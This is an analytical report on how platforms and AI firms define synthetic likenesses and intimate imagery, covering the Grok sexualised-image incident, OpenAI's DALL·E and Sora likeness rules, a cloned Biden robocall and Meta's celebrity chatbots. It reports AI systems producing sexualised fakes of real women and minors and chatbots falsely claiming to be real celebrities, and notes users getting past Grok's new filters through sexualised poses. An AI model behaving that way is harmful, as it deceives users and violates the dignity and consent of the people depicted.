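Meta has made one of the four changes as the Board proposed it, removing the word "photoshop". Its *Bullying and Harassment* policy now refers to "derogatory sexualized drawings or digitally created/altered content". The rule still includes "derogatory" and is still part of the bullying policy.

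In October 2025 Meta added a parenthesis to its rule on non-consensual intimate imagery to include AI-generated images. Meta considers this to have implemented the recommendation to move the rule, while the Board describes the recommendation as "reframed". The parenthesis is in the condition about nudity, so an AI image can now count as intimate, but Meta does not treat the use of AI as a sign that the person did not consent.

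The change log in Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* also shows a one-word revision in the opposite direction, which narrowed a rule. The rule had covered imagery that was non-commercial *or* produced in a private setting, and it now covers only imagery that is both. The setting condition fits synthetic images poorly, because their setting is whatever the software generated. An AI image of a woman undressed in a park apparently falls outside the rule, though other Meta rules may still apply. The same standard now bans promoting "nudify" apps, which make fake nudes from ordinary photographs, and "AI kissing" apps. This ban applies to promoting the tools, whether or not anyone posts an image made with them.

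Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy has probably done more to address the plainest cases. It now covers AI-generated nudity regardless of consent and whether or not the image looks photorealistic, but only if the image shows what the policy counts as nudity.

### One video, two meanings of "near nude"

In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly made with AI, of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Two users reported it for pornography, and no human reviewed their reports. One of them appealed, saying that the video impersonated a friend who had not agreed to it and had since closed her account. Meta's specialists reviewed the video only when the Board raised the case, and they left it up but restricted it to adults.

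The Oversight Board's 2026 ruling *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* notes that three of Meta's policies use the term "near nudity", but the policy on sexual exploitation defines it more broadly, to include people in lingerie or sleepwear.

| Meta's rule | Is the woman nearly nude? | Does Meta need evidence of non-consent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | No | No | Stays up, for adults only |
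| Sexualised drawings or altered content | No, and her pose is not "sexually suggestive" either | No | Stays up |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Yes, because of the lingerie | Yes | Stays up, because she had not reported it |

Meta's two rules that assume non-consent define near nudity narrowly, and the rule that defines it broadly requires proof of non-consent. Meta chose the narrow definition to protect harmless swimwear and underwear pictures from a rule that ignores consent, and the broad one because it is safer where a person has complained. Together, however, the rules missed a sexualised fake of a private woman unless she found and reported it herself. Meta said that, without a report, it had no indication that she was "a real person".

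The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and said that AI-generated impersonation is "non-consensual by default". It asked Meta to treat sexualised AI impersonation as a signal of non-consent, to give it its own category in reporting forms, and to let users name trusted friends or relatives who can report for them. Meta had objected to reports by third parties, saying that it cannot verify them and that people could use them to remove images that consenting adults had chosen to share. Letting users name these people in advance answers much of that objection, though it would not have helped this woman, who no longer had an account.

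The Board suggested that Meta may conclude that the person in a post is invented if the post discloses its use of AI and nothing in it points to an actual person. This signal also has a limit, because a stranger sees no such clues in a fake of a private woman either. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* distinguishes the harm of sexualising a person without consent from the harm of fabricating a person's likeness without permission. A rule about the second harm would not depend on how much skin the video shows.

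### X's and xAI's rules before the Grok incident

Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, has an account on X that responds to users' posts. In late 2025, X users could ask it to alter photographs of real people, and it published the results on the platform. xAI's usage policy applied to the request, and X's community standards applied to the post. Because xAI and X belonged to the same group, that group could see both the request and the image, which few other rule-makers can.

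xAI (2025) published the usage policy that took effect that January. Among its examples of illegal use were "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", violating a person's privacy or right to publicity, and "the sexualization or exploitation of children".

X's *Private Content* (2024) banned sharing "sexual, nude, or intimate media" without the permission of the person involved. Its only example of a digital fake was an image that put someone's face "onto another person's nude body". X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2021) had already used that example, which describes the face-swapping typical of early deepfakes.

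Many of the Grok images put women into bikinis or transparent clothing. They differ from X's example because the face stays on a photograph of the woman's own body, and the body is not nude. The list of examples was not exhaustive, so a moderator could have classed a bikini edit as "sexual" media, but nothing in the text required it. X's other rules suggested that such images were acceptable. When X relaxed its adult content rules in 2024, it listed "modeling or beach photos" among the exceptions, according to BetaNews' *Ex-Twitter X goes XXX with relaxation of adult content rules* (2024). That exception did not address whether the bikini in a photo was real or had been added by editing.

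xAI's word "pornographic" left the same gap. A swimsuit picture is not normally pornography, and a transparent top is arguable. The clause on privacy and publicity might have applied to both, but it was so general that neither a user nor a model could easily tell what it required.

X also had a rule against sharing any media of private individuals, clothed or not, without their permission. The rule required a complaint from the person or a representative, did not protect public figures, and exempted media that was already publicly available. A woman who had posted the original photograph herself could expect a dispute over whether the exemption covered the altered version. The list of violations that anyone could report also left out the example about fakes.

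The gap was foreseeable. In the Board's 2024 case, WITNESS cited a deepfake of a Bangladeshi politician in a bikini, which could be especially harmful there but might not be actionable elsewhere. In 2026, experts told the Board that many platforms define sexual harm in Western terms, and that in some conservative communities even a fully clothed fake of a woman with men can lead to violence.

The rule on children had no such gap, since "sexualization" does not require nudity. On 2 January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* reported that Grok had made and published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently in breach of xAI's policy. Because Grok made images of both children and adults, the narrow wording of the rule on adults cannot explain the whole incident, although it may explain why nobody treated the adult images as violations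 at first.

### How many images?

The two main estimates cover the days around the New Year. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X over 11 days. It classed about 65% of the sample as sexualised, and from this estimated that Grok had posted roughly three million sexualised images, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Belanger (2026), in *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, dates the start of that 11-day period to a post in which Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times estimated more conservatively that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images posted over nine days were sexualised images of women.

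Both totals depend on the Center's definition of a sexualised image, which included people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses. Much of what it counted would therefore not have been nudity under X's rules at the time. The Center also examined the images but not the requests, so it could not tell whether Grok had undressed someone or had edited a picture that was already revealing. The total for non-consensual edits is probably lower than three million, but it would still be very large even if only a small fraction qualified.

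The estimate for children rests on roughly a hundred images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives it a margin of about a fifth either way. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) presents it as "at least" 23,000 items of child sexual abuse material. That claim is stronger than the method supports, because the figure is a central estimate and "sexualised" is a broader category than many legal definitions of abuse material. Even the low end of the range would mean well over a thousand sexualised images of children a day.

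### The restrictions of January 2026

X first responded by warning its users. At the start of January, its Safety account said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it (quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The warning held users responsible for images that Grok had produced and published. It also covered only "illegal" content, which in many places did not include bikini edits.

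The product changes came in the following two weeks:

1. In the week of 5 January X put the generation and editing of images by the Grok account behind a paywall. This reduced the number of people who could make the images but did not change what a subscriber could make.
2. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop people using Grok's account to edit pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) notes that this applied to paying subscribers too.
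3. X also said that Grok would no longer generate images of real people in a state of undress "where it is illegal", as SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reported.

The announcement of 14 January described the actual images much more closely than any of the written rules, since it mentioned bikinis. But like those rules, it applied only under specific conditions, which concerned editing, real people, clothing and the Grok account on X. Read literally, it could even mean photographs of people who were already wearing bikinis, though readers generally understood it to mean edits that put people into them.

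Defining sexualised images by clothing turned out to be too narrow. After X's announcement, Peters (2026) found in *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people* that it was still easy to get Grok to alter photographs to show real people in sexualised poses. An altered image can sexualise someone through posture or situation without removing any clothes, so a filter that looks for swimwear will miss some of the same harm.

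IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED was still finding sexualised fakes of famous women made with Grok months after xAI's pledge. It also quotes Musk's position that Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". That policy requires the system to determine whether the person in an image is real, which is easy when a user uploads a photograph but harder when a generated woman resembles an actress.

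### Did the written rules change?

The rules did change, but later than the product. In *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*, Duong (2026) recorded only one text change for late January, and it affected only X's British pages. It expanded the description of automated enforcement to protect children and added links for complaints under the UK's Online Safety Act, but did not redefine synthetic sexual content.

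xAI's usage policy eventually acquired a ban on "undressing or nudifying real persons". ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026), a record kept by a service that tracks companies' terms, found the clause in a version it captured on 12 July 2026, so xAI had added it by then and possibly earlier. The current text took effect on 14 August under the name of SpaceX Super Intelligence, the company that now issues SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* for Grok. SpaceXSI (2026) also forbids altering a real person's image or likeness to show them "in an intimate or sexual context", and it keeps the old ban on pornographic likenesses.

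X rewrote its own rule the same month. X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2026) bans content that "sexualizes or exposes an identifiable real adult without their explicit consent". It covers AI edits and requests to an AI tool for such an image, even if the tool refuses. The table compares how the old and new texts treat four kinds of edit to an ordinary photograph of a woman, made without her consent.

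| The edit shows her | X, March 2024 | xAI, January 2025 | X, August 2026 | SpaceXSI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude | Forbidden, as nude media | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| In transparent clothing | Unclear | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| In a bikini | Probably allowed, unless a moderator calls it "sexual" | Probably allowed | Forbidden if it "sexualizes or exposes" her | Probably forbidden, as "undressing" |
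| Fully clothed in a sexual pose | Unclear | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The new definitions depend on what the edit does to the person instead of how much of her body is bare. That closes most of the gap but requires more judgement. If a fan changes the team colours in a photograph of a swimmer, someone has to decide whether the edited photograph "sexualizes" her, and people will disagree about harder examples.

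X's new exceptions are also open to interpretation. It allows "political satire, memes, humor or non-sexual edits critical of public figures". If "non-sexual" applies only to "edits", then a sexual meme about a politician is arguably exempt, which would remove much of the rule's protection for the women such fakes often target. A sensible moderator would apply the word to the whole list, but the wording is ambiguous. X also accepts a friendly public reply from the person shown as a sign of explicit consent, but someone who plays along with a joke under social pressure may not have agreed to the next image or to wider sharing.

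X made reporting easier by letting anyone report this content. If the image is not explicit and X cannot tell whether the person shown consented, it limits the post's visibility until it hears from that person. The 2021 policy promised to suspend the original poster of non-consensual intimate media "immediately and permanently", but X now says only that it "may" suspend the account. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) audited X's reporting tools before the Grok incident to test how far its written promises affect what it removes.

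### What regulators have done

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, two days before X restricted the edits. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The investigation was still running in October, when Ofcom (2026) published an update alongside an assessment of how X handles reports of hate and terror content. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) led with the hate and terror material.

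California Attorney General Rob Bonta called the volume of images "shocking" and urged xAI to act, while the state investigated whether the images broke its laws. In February, 61 data protection authorities jointly warned about AI image tools built into social media.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 3 December 2026 Vergnolle still described the case as a test of whether that law works, and asked whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should enforce the rules it has. The question is fair, because the duty to assess and reduce risks doesn't depend on whether a bikini counts as nudity, so a regulator can ask whether the company considered what would happen when it connected an image editor to a social network.

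None of these investigations had produced a published penalty over Grok's images by early December. Victims could also act on their own, but Belanger reported that asking Grok to delete an image might bind them to terms that require lawsuits in a court of xAI's choosing.

### What the law counts as intimate

X blocks some images only where they are illegal, so legal definitions now affect which images Grok will generate. Those definitions differ most on the images that caused the trouble.

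The US Take It Down Act, signed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It applies to images showing uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, sexual fluids, or sexually explicit conduct. A fake must also be indistinguishable from a real image to a reasonable person, and publishing is a crime only if the publisher intended or caused harm. X's *US Take It Down Act* page gives people in the United States a separate way to report images under this law, even if they don't have an X account.

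A bikini edit is outside that definition, however humiliating it is. Whether transparent clothing is covered depends on whether a nipple visible through fabric counts as "uncovered", which is open to dispute. The realism requirement leaves another gap, since a crude fake, or perhaps one whose caption admits that AI made it, may not be "indistinguishable" from a photograph. Congress took that requirement from the law of deception, although these images can harm people without deceiving anyone.

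The law of England and Wales is broader. It is an offence to share an image that shows, or appears to show, a person in an "intimate state" without their consent. An intimate state includes having exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, which the statute counts as exposed if they are visible through wet or transparent clothing or covered only by underwear. It also includes doing something that a reasonable person would consider sexual. Since February 2026 it has been an offence to create such an image of an adult, or to ask someone else to create it, even if nobody shares it. But the statute mentions underwear, not swimwear. A prosecutor could argue that a bikini covers no more than underwear does, and a defendant could answer that people wear bikinis in public.

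In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. That duty also covers only images that meet the legal definition.

The EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit or intimate content, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026. It moves the legal duty from the person who shares a picture to the company whose system makes it, so a victim does not have to find each copy. Whether it covers images of people in swimwear depends on how regulators and courts interpret "intimate".

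| The edit shows her | US Take It Down Act | England and Wales | EU ban on tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude | Covered, if realistic | Covered | Covered |
| In transparent clothing | Disputable | Covered, if the body is visible through it | Probably covered |
| In underwear | Not covered | Covered | Depends on "intimate" |
| In a bikini | Not covered | Disputable | Depends on "intimate" |
| Fully clothed in a sexual pose | Covered only if the conduct is sexually explicit | Covered, if a reasonable person would consider it sexual | Depends on the pose |

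These differences matter because the block presumably depends on the location of the person using Grok, not the person in the photograph. If X applied it strictly, a user in Manchester could not generate an image of a British woman in her underwear, but a user in a country without such a law could, and people in Britain might then see it on X.

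## Whose face, voice or style do the rules protect?

Bans on non-consensual intimate images protect, at least in principle, almost anyone a viewer can recognise. Rules on ordinary likenesses, where the person is clothed and saying or doing something invented, usually protect some people more than others. This difference comes from the subject element of the definition, which specifies whose face, voice or style counts. Companies have sorted subjects into private persons, living public figures, politicians, the dead, and artists with a recognisable style. OpenAI has changed how it treats most of these classes at least once since 2022, so its rules best show what each class gains or loses.

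Whom a rule protects depends partly on how image generators work. A model trained on thousands of photographs of a film star can often draw the star from the name alone, but to get a likeness of a neighbour, a user has to upload a photograph. Rules on typed prompts therefore mainly protect famous people, while rules on uploads mainly protect everyone else.

### DALL·E's bans and the opt-out that replaced them

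OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 began with strict rules on images of real people. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) reprints its content policy of 20 July 2022. The policy banned "politicians" as political content, along with ballot boxes and protests. It also banned images of public figures, "including celebrities", and, to prevent deepfakes, uploads of any realistic face, even the user's own.

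These rules left few gaps for deepfakes of real people, but they also banned far too many legitimate uses. A cartoonist could not draw a prime minister, and a history teacher could not illustrate a protest. Grimm's first request, for a crucified pope as painted by Francis Bacon, produced a warning about possible suspension that did not identify the rule it was based on. The reason may have been that the pope is a public figure, or that the image would be violent or shocking. Bacon's name should not have mattered, because the policy had no rule on artistic style.

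OpenAI dropped the ban on faces in September 2022 but kept the ban on public figures until March 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company would no longer block pictures of adult public figures, a change it hoped would help educational, historical, satirical and political uses. Public figures who objected could opt out. OpenAI would still try to block photorealistic images of famous children, and erotic, hateful and some violent material. Politicians, whose images had once been covered by two separate bans, now had the same protection as other public figures.

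Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the opt-out in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang did not want the company to decide who was "important enough", so it let anyone the model could depict decide for themselves. This avoids having to define a public figure, but it puts the burden on the people depicted. BGR asked where the opt-out list was and why OpenAI had not announced it before releasing the generator. That is a fair complaint, since people cannot use an opt-out they have not heard of. By July, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) offered a form for opting out.

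The July rules also barred users from editing an image of any real person without that person's explicit consent, but let them generate a public figure from a text prompt without consent. A user who altered a real photograph to show a senator asleep during a debate broke the rules. Generating an equally realistic picture from scratch was allowed if the aim was not to impersonate, harass or harm the senator, even though a viewer could not tell which method the user had chosen.

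### Living artists and studio styles

In the March 2025 release, OpenAI also added a refusal for any request for an image "in the style of a living artist", and described it as a conservative response to concerns in the creative community.

Users had meanwhile begun turning their photographs into scenes resembling the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *Spirited Away*. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had done the same with his profile picture. Despite that headline, OpenAI allowed studio styles, and its written refusal covered only those of living artists. Yet much of what people recognise as the Ghibli style comes from the studio's living co-founder, Hayao Miyazaki. Under the written rule, a request should have been refused if it named Miyazaki but not if it named the studio.

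There is a case for treating a studio's style differently from an individual artist's, because hundreds of people contribute to it. Copyright doesn't settle the matter, since it generally protects particular works and not styles, whoever created them. In practice the rule favours an illustrator with a well-known name over an animator who spent a career at a studio. It also covers only living artists, so it doesn't protect Bacon's style. The resemblance that worried OpenAI arose when a prompt used an artist's name, so a user may be able to get round the rule by describing the brushwork and palette instead.

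### Sora 2: opt-in for the living, nothing for the dead

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes video with sound, and an app for sharing the results. Sora's rule on living people reversed the one for ChatGPT's images. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), Sora would not generate public figures from text, and would block depictions of any real person who had not opted in through "cameo", a feature that let users offer their own likeness and control who could use it.

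The rule failed almost at once for the actor Bryan Cranston. Users in the invitation-only launch generated his face and voice, and he alerted the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. In a joint statement of 20 October, reprinted in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025), OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations", and the parties agreed that OpenAI had required opt-in from the start.

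The wording fully covered Cranston, so the filters were at fault. OpenAI's published tests did not reveal this problem. They covered six categories, including sexual content using a real person's likeness, where the filters blocked 98.4% of unsafe videos. None measured whether Sora refused to depict a person who had not opted in.

The rule did not cover the dead. The system card did not mention them, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to PCMag that Sora allowed videos of historical figures, according to Android Authority. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) mentions videos of Michael Jackson performing stand-up comedy and Stephen Hawking doing tricks in his wheelchair. Michigan Public (2025) described nastier fakes in which Martin Luther King Jr. stole from a grocery shop and sped away from the police. In another, King made monkey noises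 during the "I Have a Dream" speech, according to a Washington Post report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025).

Hardly anyone would have taken these videos for real footage, so a rule against deception would not have covered most of them. That includes OpenAI's own clause on likeness, which applies only where the result could confuse people about authenticity. The relatives' complaint was about dignity. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. Kelly Carlin-McCall, the daughter of the comedian George Carlin, told followers she received emails about such videos every day.

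### How the dead acquired a right to object

OpenAI made two concessions. By 8 October it was telling reporters that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it not to use those figures' likenesses. It did not explain to Axios what "recently" meant. Williams had been dead for 11 years, Carlin for 17 and King for 57. A ten-year limit would have excluded all three, though each had a daughter who objected publicly.

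Late on Thursday 16 October (Friday the 17th in several reports), OpenAI and King's estate announced a pause on videos of King. The announcement also dropped the word "recently", so the representatives or estate owners of any historical figure could now ask for that person to be left out. TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* noted that the company acted only after the estate asked.

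Engadget reported that OpenAI accepted in the announcement that public figures and their families have the final say over their likeness. Taken at face value, that principle supports asking families first, but OpenAI let users depict dead people until somebody with authority complained. King has a famous name and an organised estate with lawyers, while a minor singer who died without a will may have nobody whom OpenAI would recognise as a representative. Heirs can also disagree with one another.

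Giving heirs control also has drawbacks, and OpenAI's appeal to "strong free speech interests" had some merit. Historians, satirists and film-makers routinely portray the dead without permission, and a dictator's grandchildren should not be able to veto an unflattering portrait. The King estate has gone to court over broadcasters' use of the "I Have a Dream" speech. The law varies by American state. California, for example, lets heirs control many commercial uses of a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death.

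OpenAI could have let Sora users depict historical figures, including King, and blocked only degrading or racist scenes, whoever the subject was. That rule would have blocked the grocery shop and monkey-noise videos while still letting students use King in a school project. It would have been harder to enforce, because software would have to recognise degrading or racist content rather than just King's likeness.

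### Cartoon characters

OpenAI had a different rule for copyrighted characters. Before the launch, it told studios and talent agencies that Sora might use their characters unless they opted out. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, OpenAI would not accept a blanket opt-out for all of a studio's works, and owners had to report the violations they found. Cartoon Brew reported that agencies and studios told their clients to opt out.

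The policy lasted three days. On 3 October Altman, in *Sora update #1*, promised rights holders "more granular control", "similar to the opt-in model for likeness" but with extra settings, including one to block a character entirely. He also planned to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear, and warned that some unwanted videos would still get through. He did not say in the post that Sora would block every character until its owner agreed, though most readers probably took it that way.

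In the first half of October, a film studio had been promised something close to opt-in control over the use of a cartoon animal, while the King family had no recognised right to object. The simplest explanation is that studios own copyrights, which apply across the United States, and have a long record of suing over them. Families of the dead had to rely mainly on public sympathy, which took two weeks longer to have an effect.

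### What became of Sora's rules

On 11 November, after these changes, the consumer group Public Citizen asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2, accusing the company of "reckless disregard" for product safety and people's rights to their own likeness (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI kept the product and later relaxed the rule for private persons. At launch it had restricted uploads that showed a photorealistic person, but its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), dated 23 March, describes letting users make videos from photographs of family and friends if they attest that the people pictured have consented.

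That changed what counted as consent. With cameo, which OpenAI had since renamed "characters", the person depicted gave consent, could see every video made with their likeness, including other users' drafts, and could revoke access. With an uploaded photograph, the only evidence of consent was the uploader's word. OpenAI applied stricter filters and permanent watermarks to these videos, but it described no way for the person in the photograph to find out about them.

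The rules had little time to make a difference. On 24 March, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down to concentrate its staff and scarce computing power elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app closed on 26 April, and developers' access was scheduled to end on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. OpenAI did not cite the disputes over likeness as a reason in these announcements.

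The table follows OpenAI's rules for three classes of person.

| Rule | Private person | Living public figure | Dead public figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E, July 2022 | No uploads of realistic faces, even the user's own | Forbidden, and politicians doubly so | Forbidden on a literal reading |
| ChatGPT images, 2025 | No edits without explicit consent | Allowed for adults until they opt out | Not mentioned |
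| Sora 2, 30 September 2025 | Only by opting in | Only by opting in | Allowed |
| Sora 2, 16 October 2025 | Only by opting in | Only by opting in | King blocked, others allowed until a representative objects |
| Sora, March 2026 | Allowed if the uploader attests to consent | Only by opting in | Not mentioned |

The general clause on likeness remains in the OpenAI policy that took effect on 20 November 2026, and OpenAI's summary of the changes in that version does not mention likeness. The clause does not distinguish between famous and unknown people, and it does not mention the dead, who cannot consent.

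OpenAI's ChatGPT image generator became more realistic, and OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 named convincing deepfakes of real people as a new risk. Testers used prompts written to produce forbidden images, and a grader judged 685 of the results to be violations. The filters missed 27 of these. In the slower "thinking" mode, they missed 58 of 464. The figures cover every kind of forbidden image, not only likenesses, but they suggest that a user who keeps trying will sometimes succeed.

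### A president's voice on the telephone

On 21 January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician in New Orleans to make the recording. The security company Pindrop traced the voice to tools made by ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning firm. ElevenLabs then suspended the account responsible.

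ElevenLabs' guidance at the time advised users to get permission before cloning a voice. It allowed cloning without permission for some non-commercial purposes, including political speech that contributed to public debate. No sensible reading of that exception covers a call that impersonates a president to keep his supporters at home. But the exception depended on the user's purpose, which ElevenLabs could not know before its tool produced the clone.

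The company's remedy was a list of "no-go voices". Its system would try to detect and block clones of candidates in presidential and prime ministerial elections, starting with the United States and Britain. This changed the test from the purpose of a clone to the identity of the person cloned, which software can check in advance. But the list protected very few people. It did not cover candidates for governor or private people whose relatives might receive a fake call for help. Read strictly, it would not have covered Biden after he left the presidential race in July 2024.

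In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under an existing law on automated calls. The rule protects the person who receives the call, whoever's voice the call imitates, so it didn't need to list whose voices are protected.

### Chatbots labelled as parody

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's services hosted dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and faces of celebrities, such as Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez, without their permission. Users had made many of them with Meta's tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two "parody" versions of Swift. In Reuters' tests the bots often insisted they were the real celebrities, and some produced sexualised images, which Meta's rules already prohibited.

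Meta's chatbot rules forbade "direct impersonation" but accepted celebrity characters if they carried a parody label. The parody exception in Facebook's 2020 rule on manipulated media depended on whether the content was parody, and the one in X's 2023 rule depended on whether it caused confusion. Meta's chatbot exception depended only on the label, which makes it easy to check and very easy to abuse, because a label doesn't change what the bot tells people. A bot that flirts in a singer's name and claims to be her isn't commenting on her, as a parody would.

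Shortly before Reuters published, Meta deleted about a dozen of the bots, some labeled as parody and some not. It blamed the intimate images on a failure to enforce its policies. Meta had not consistently required the label, but its removal of labeled bots suggests that the label was also too weak a test. As with the bots that posed as political candidates, a disclosure at the top of the conversation could not show that the celebrity had consented.

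### Opt-in, opt-out and who has to act

In most of these cases somebody outside the company had to act before the rule or its enforcement changed.

| Case | Rule beforehand | Who acted first | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures in ChatGPT images, 2025 | Blocked | OpenAI | Allowed unless they opt out |
| Bryan Cranston on Sora | Opt-in | Cranston, then the union | Stronger filters, same rule |
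| King on Sora | Allowed | The family and the estate | King blocked, and other estates may object |
| Characters on Sora | Opt-out | Studios and agencies | A promise of something like opt-in |
| Biden's voice | Permission advised, with exceptions | Voters, reporters and Pindrop | A list of blocked candidates |
| Celebrity chatbots | Allowed with a parody label | Reuters | Meta deleted about a dozen bots |

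With an opt-out, the person depicted has to know that the product exists, find the form, prove their identity, and keep checking whether the block works. Then they have to do the same at the next company. A star with an agent can manage this, but most other people cannot. In a memo about Sora and copyright quoted by TheWrap, the leaders of SAG-AFTRA wrote, "Opt-out isn't consent". They gave Sora's cameo feature credit for being opt-in.

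Opt-in requires the company and its users to get a person's agreement before they start. It is clearly the better default for private persons, since there is seldom a public interest in a realistic video of someone's neighbour. It is much less attractive for depictions of politicians, because no minister is likely to agree to be mocked. The March 2025 opt-out doesn't fully solve that problem either. OpenAI justified it partly by the value of satire and political speech, but its wording would let a head of government end the satire by filling in the form. A rule designed for politicians would probably allow obvious caricature and forbid realistic fakes, regardless of the politician's wishes.

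Neither default works unless the filters work, as Cranston's case showed. A concession from one company also doesn't bind the others. In February 2026 SAG-AFTRA protested again, this time alleging that Seedance 2.0, a video generator from TikTok's founding company ByteDance, used union members' voices and likenesses without authorisation, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos*.

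## Why do firms write narrow definitions?

In most of the cases so far, harmful content escaped a rule because it failed to meet one condition, such as that AI made the video, that the subject speaks, or that the image shows nudity. Firms usually justify such conditions by the need for consistency and by free expression, while critics point more often to money and politics. Some firms started with broad rules and later narrowed them. OpenAI's first image policy banned all pictures of public figures, and Anthropic's 2024 policy forbade advocacy on any issue.

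### Rules that thousands of moderators can apply alike

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, and "don't drive too fast" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while whoever judges the act decides afterwards what a standard required. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, both for people deciding how to behave and for those who judge them.

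The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends heavily on the number of cases. If a rule costs D more to write than a standard and saves s on each decision, it pays for itself after D/s decisions. If the extra drafting costs $1 million and makes each decision ten cents cheaper, the rule pays for itself after ten million decisions, which is far more than most courts will ever make but not many for a large platform.

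Facebook went through this change between about 2009 and 2012. The legal scholar Kate Klonick studied internal documents and interviewed employees to learn how platforms' rules developed, as an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute recounts. In 2009 Facebook's moderators worked from a list of things to delete, about a page long, with no reasons given. Before that, they had largely been trained to take down whatever made them feel bad. This worked while most moderators and users were American college students. Then Facebook began to outsource moderation, opened offices in Dublin and Hyderabad, and gained users worldwide.

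Dave Willner, who drafted the first long set of rules, wanted any two moderators to reach the same decision on the same post. He thought forty people told to delete racist speech would disagree about what was racist, so he replaced value judgements with things a moderator could observe. For example, he said a company can tell moderators to delete photos of orange hats, but not photos of ugly clothes. The drawback is that the hat rule misses ugly coats and removes some hats that aren't ugly.

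Facebook's test for threats worked the same way. It listed four factors (time, place, method and target), and moderators removed a post that specified any three. A threat that named a victim and a weapon but no time or place would have been allowed under that test.

Consistency is a good explanation for why definitions are precise, but not for why they are narrow. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard. A ban on all digitally altered video would be precise but far too broad. The conditions in Facebook's 2020 rule were also not especially easy to apply consistently. Moderators often cannot see whether AI made a video, but they can compare a video with the original to confirm that someone slowed it down.

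Meta's later labels fit Kaplow's analysis better. "A particularly high risk" of deceiving the public is a standard, and Meta has a small group of specialists apply it. They can do so fairly consistently but can review only a few posts, as the Haifa case showed.

### Satire, art and ordinary editing

A broad ban can remove satire, art and routine editing along with deception. Facebook relied on this argument in 2020. According to Georgetown Law Technology Review's *Deepfakes in 2020* (2020), Facebook insisted that it put free expression first, especially for politicians and campaigns, and so allowed content that other platforms prohibited.

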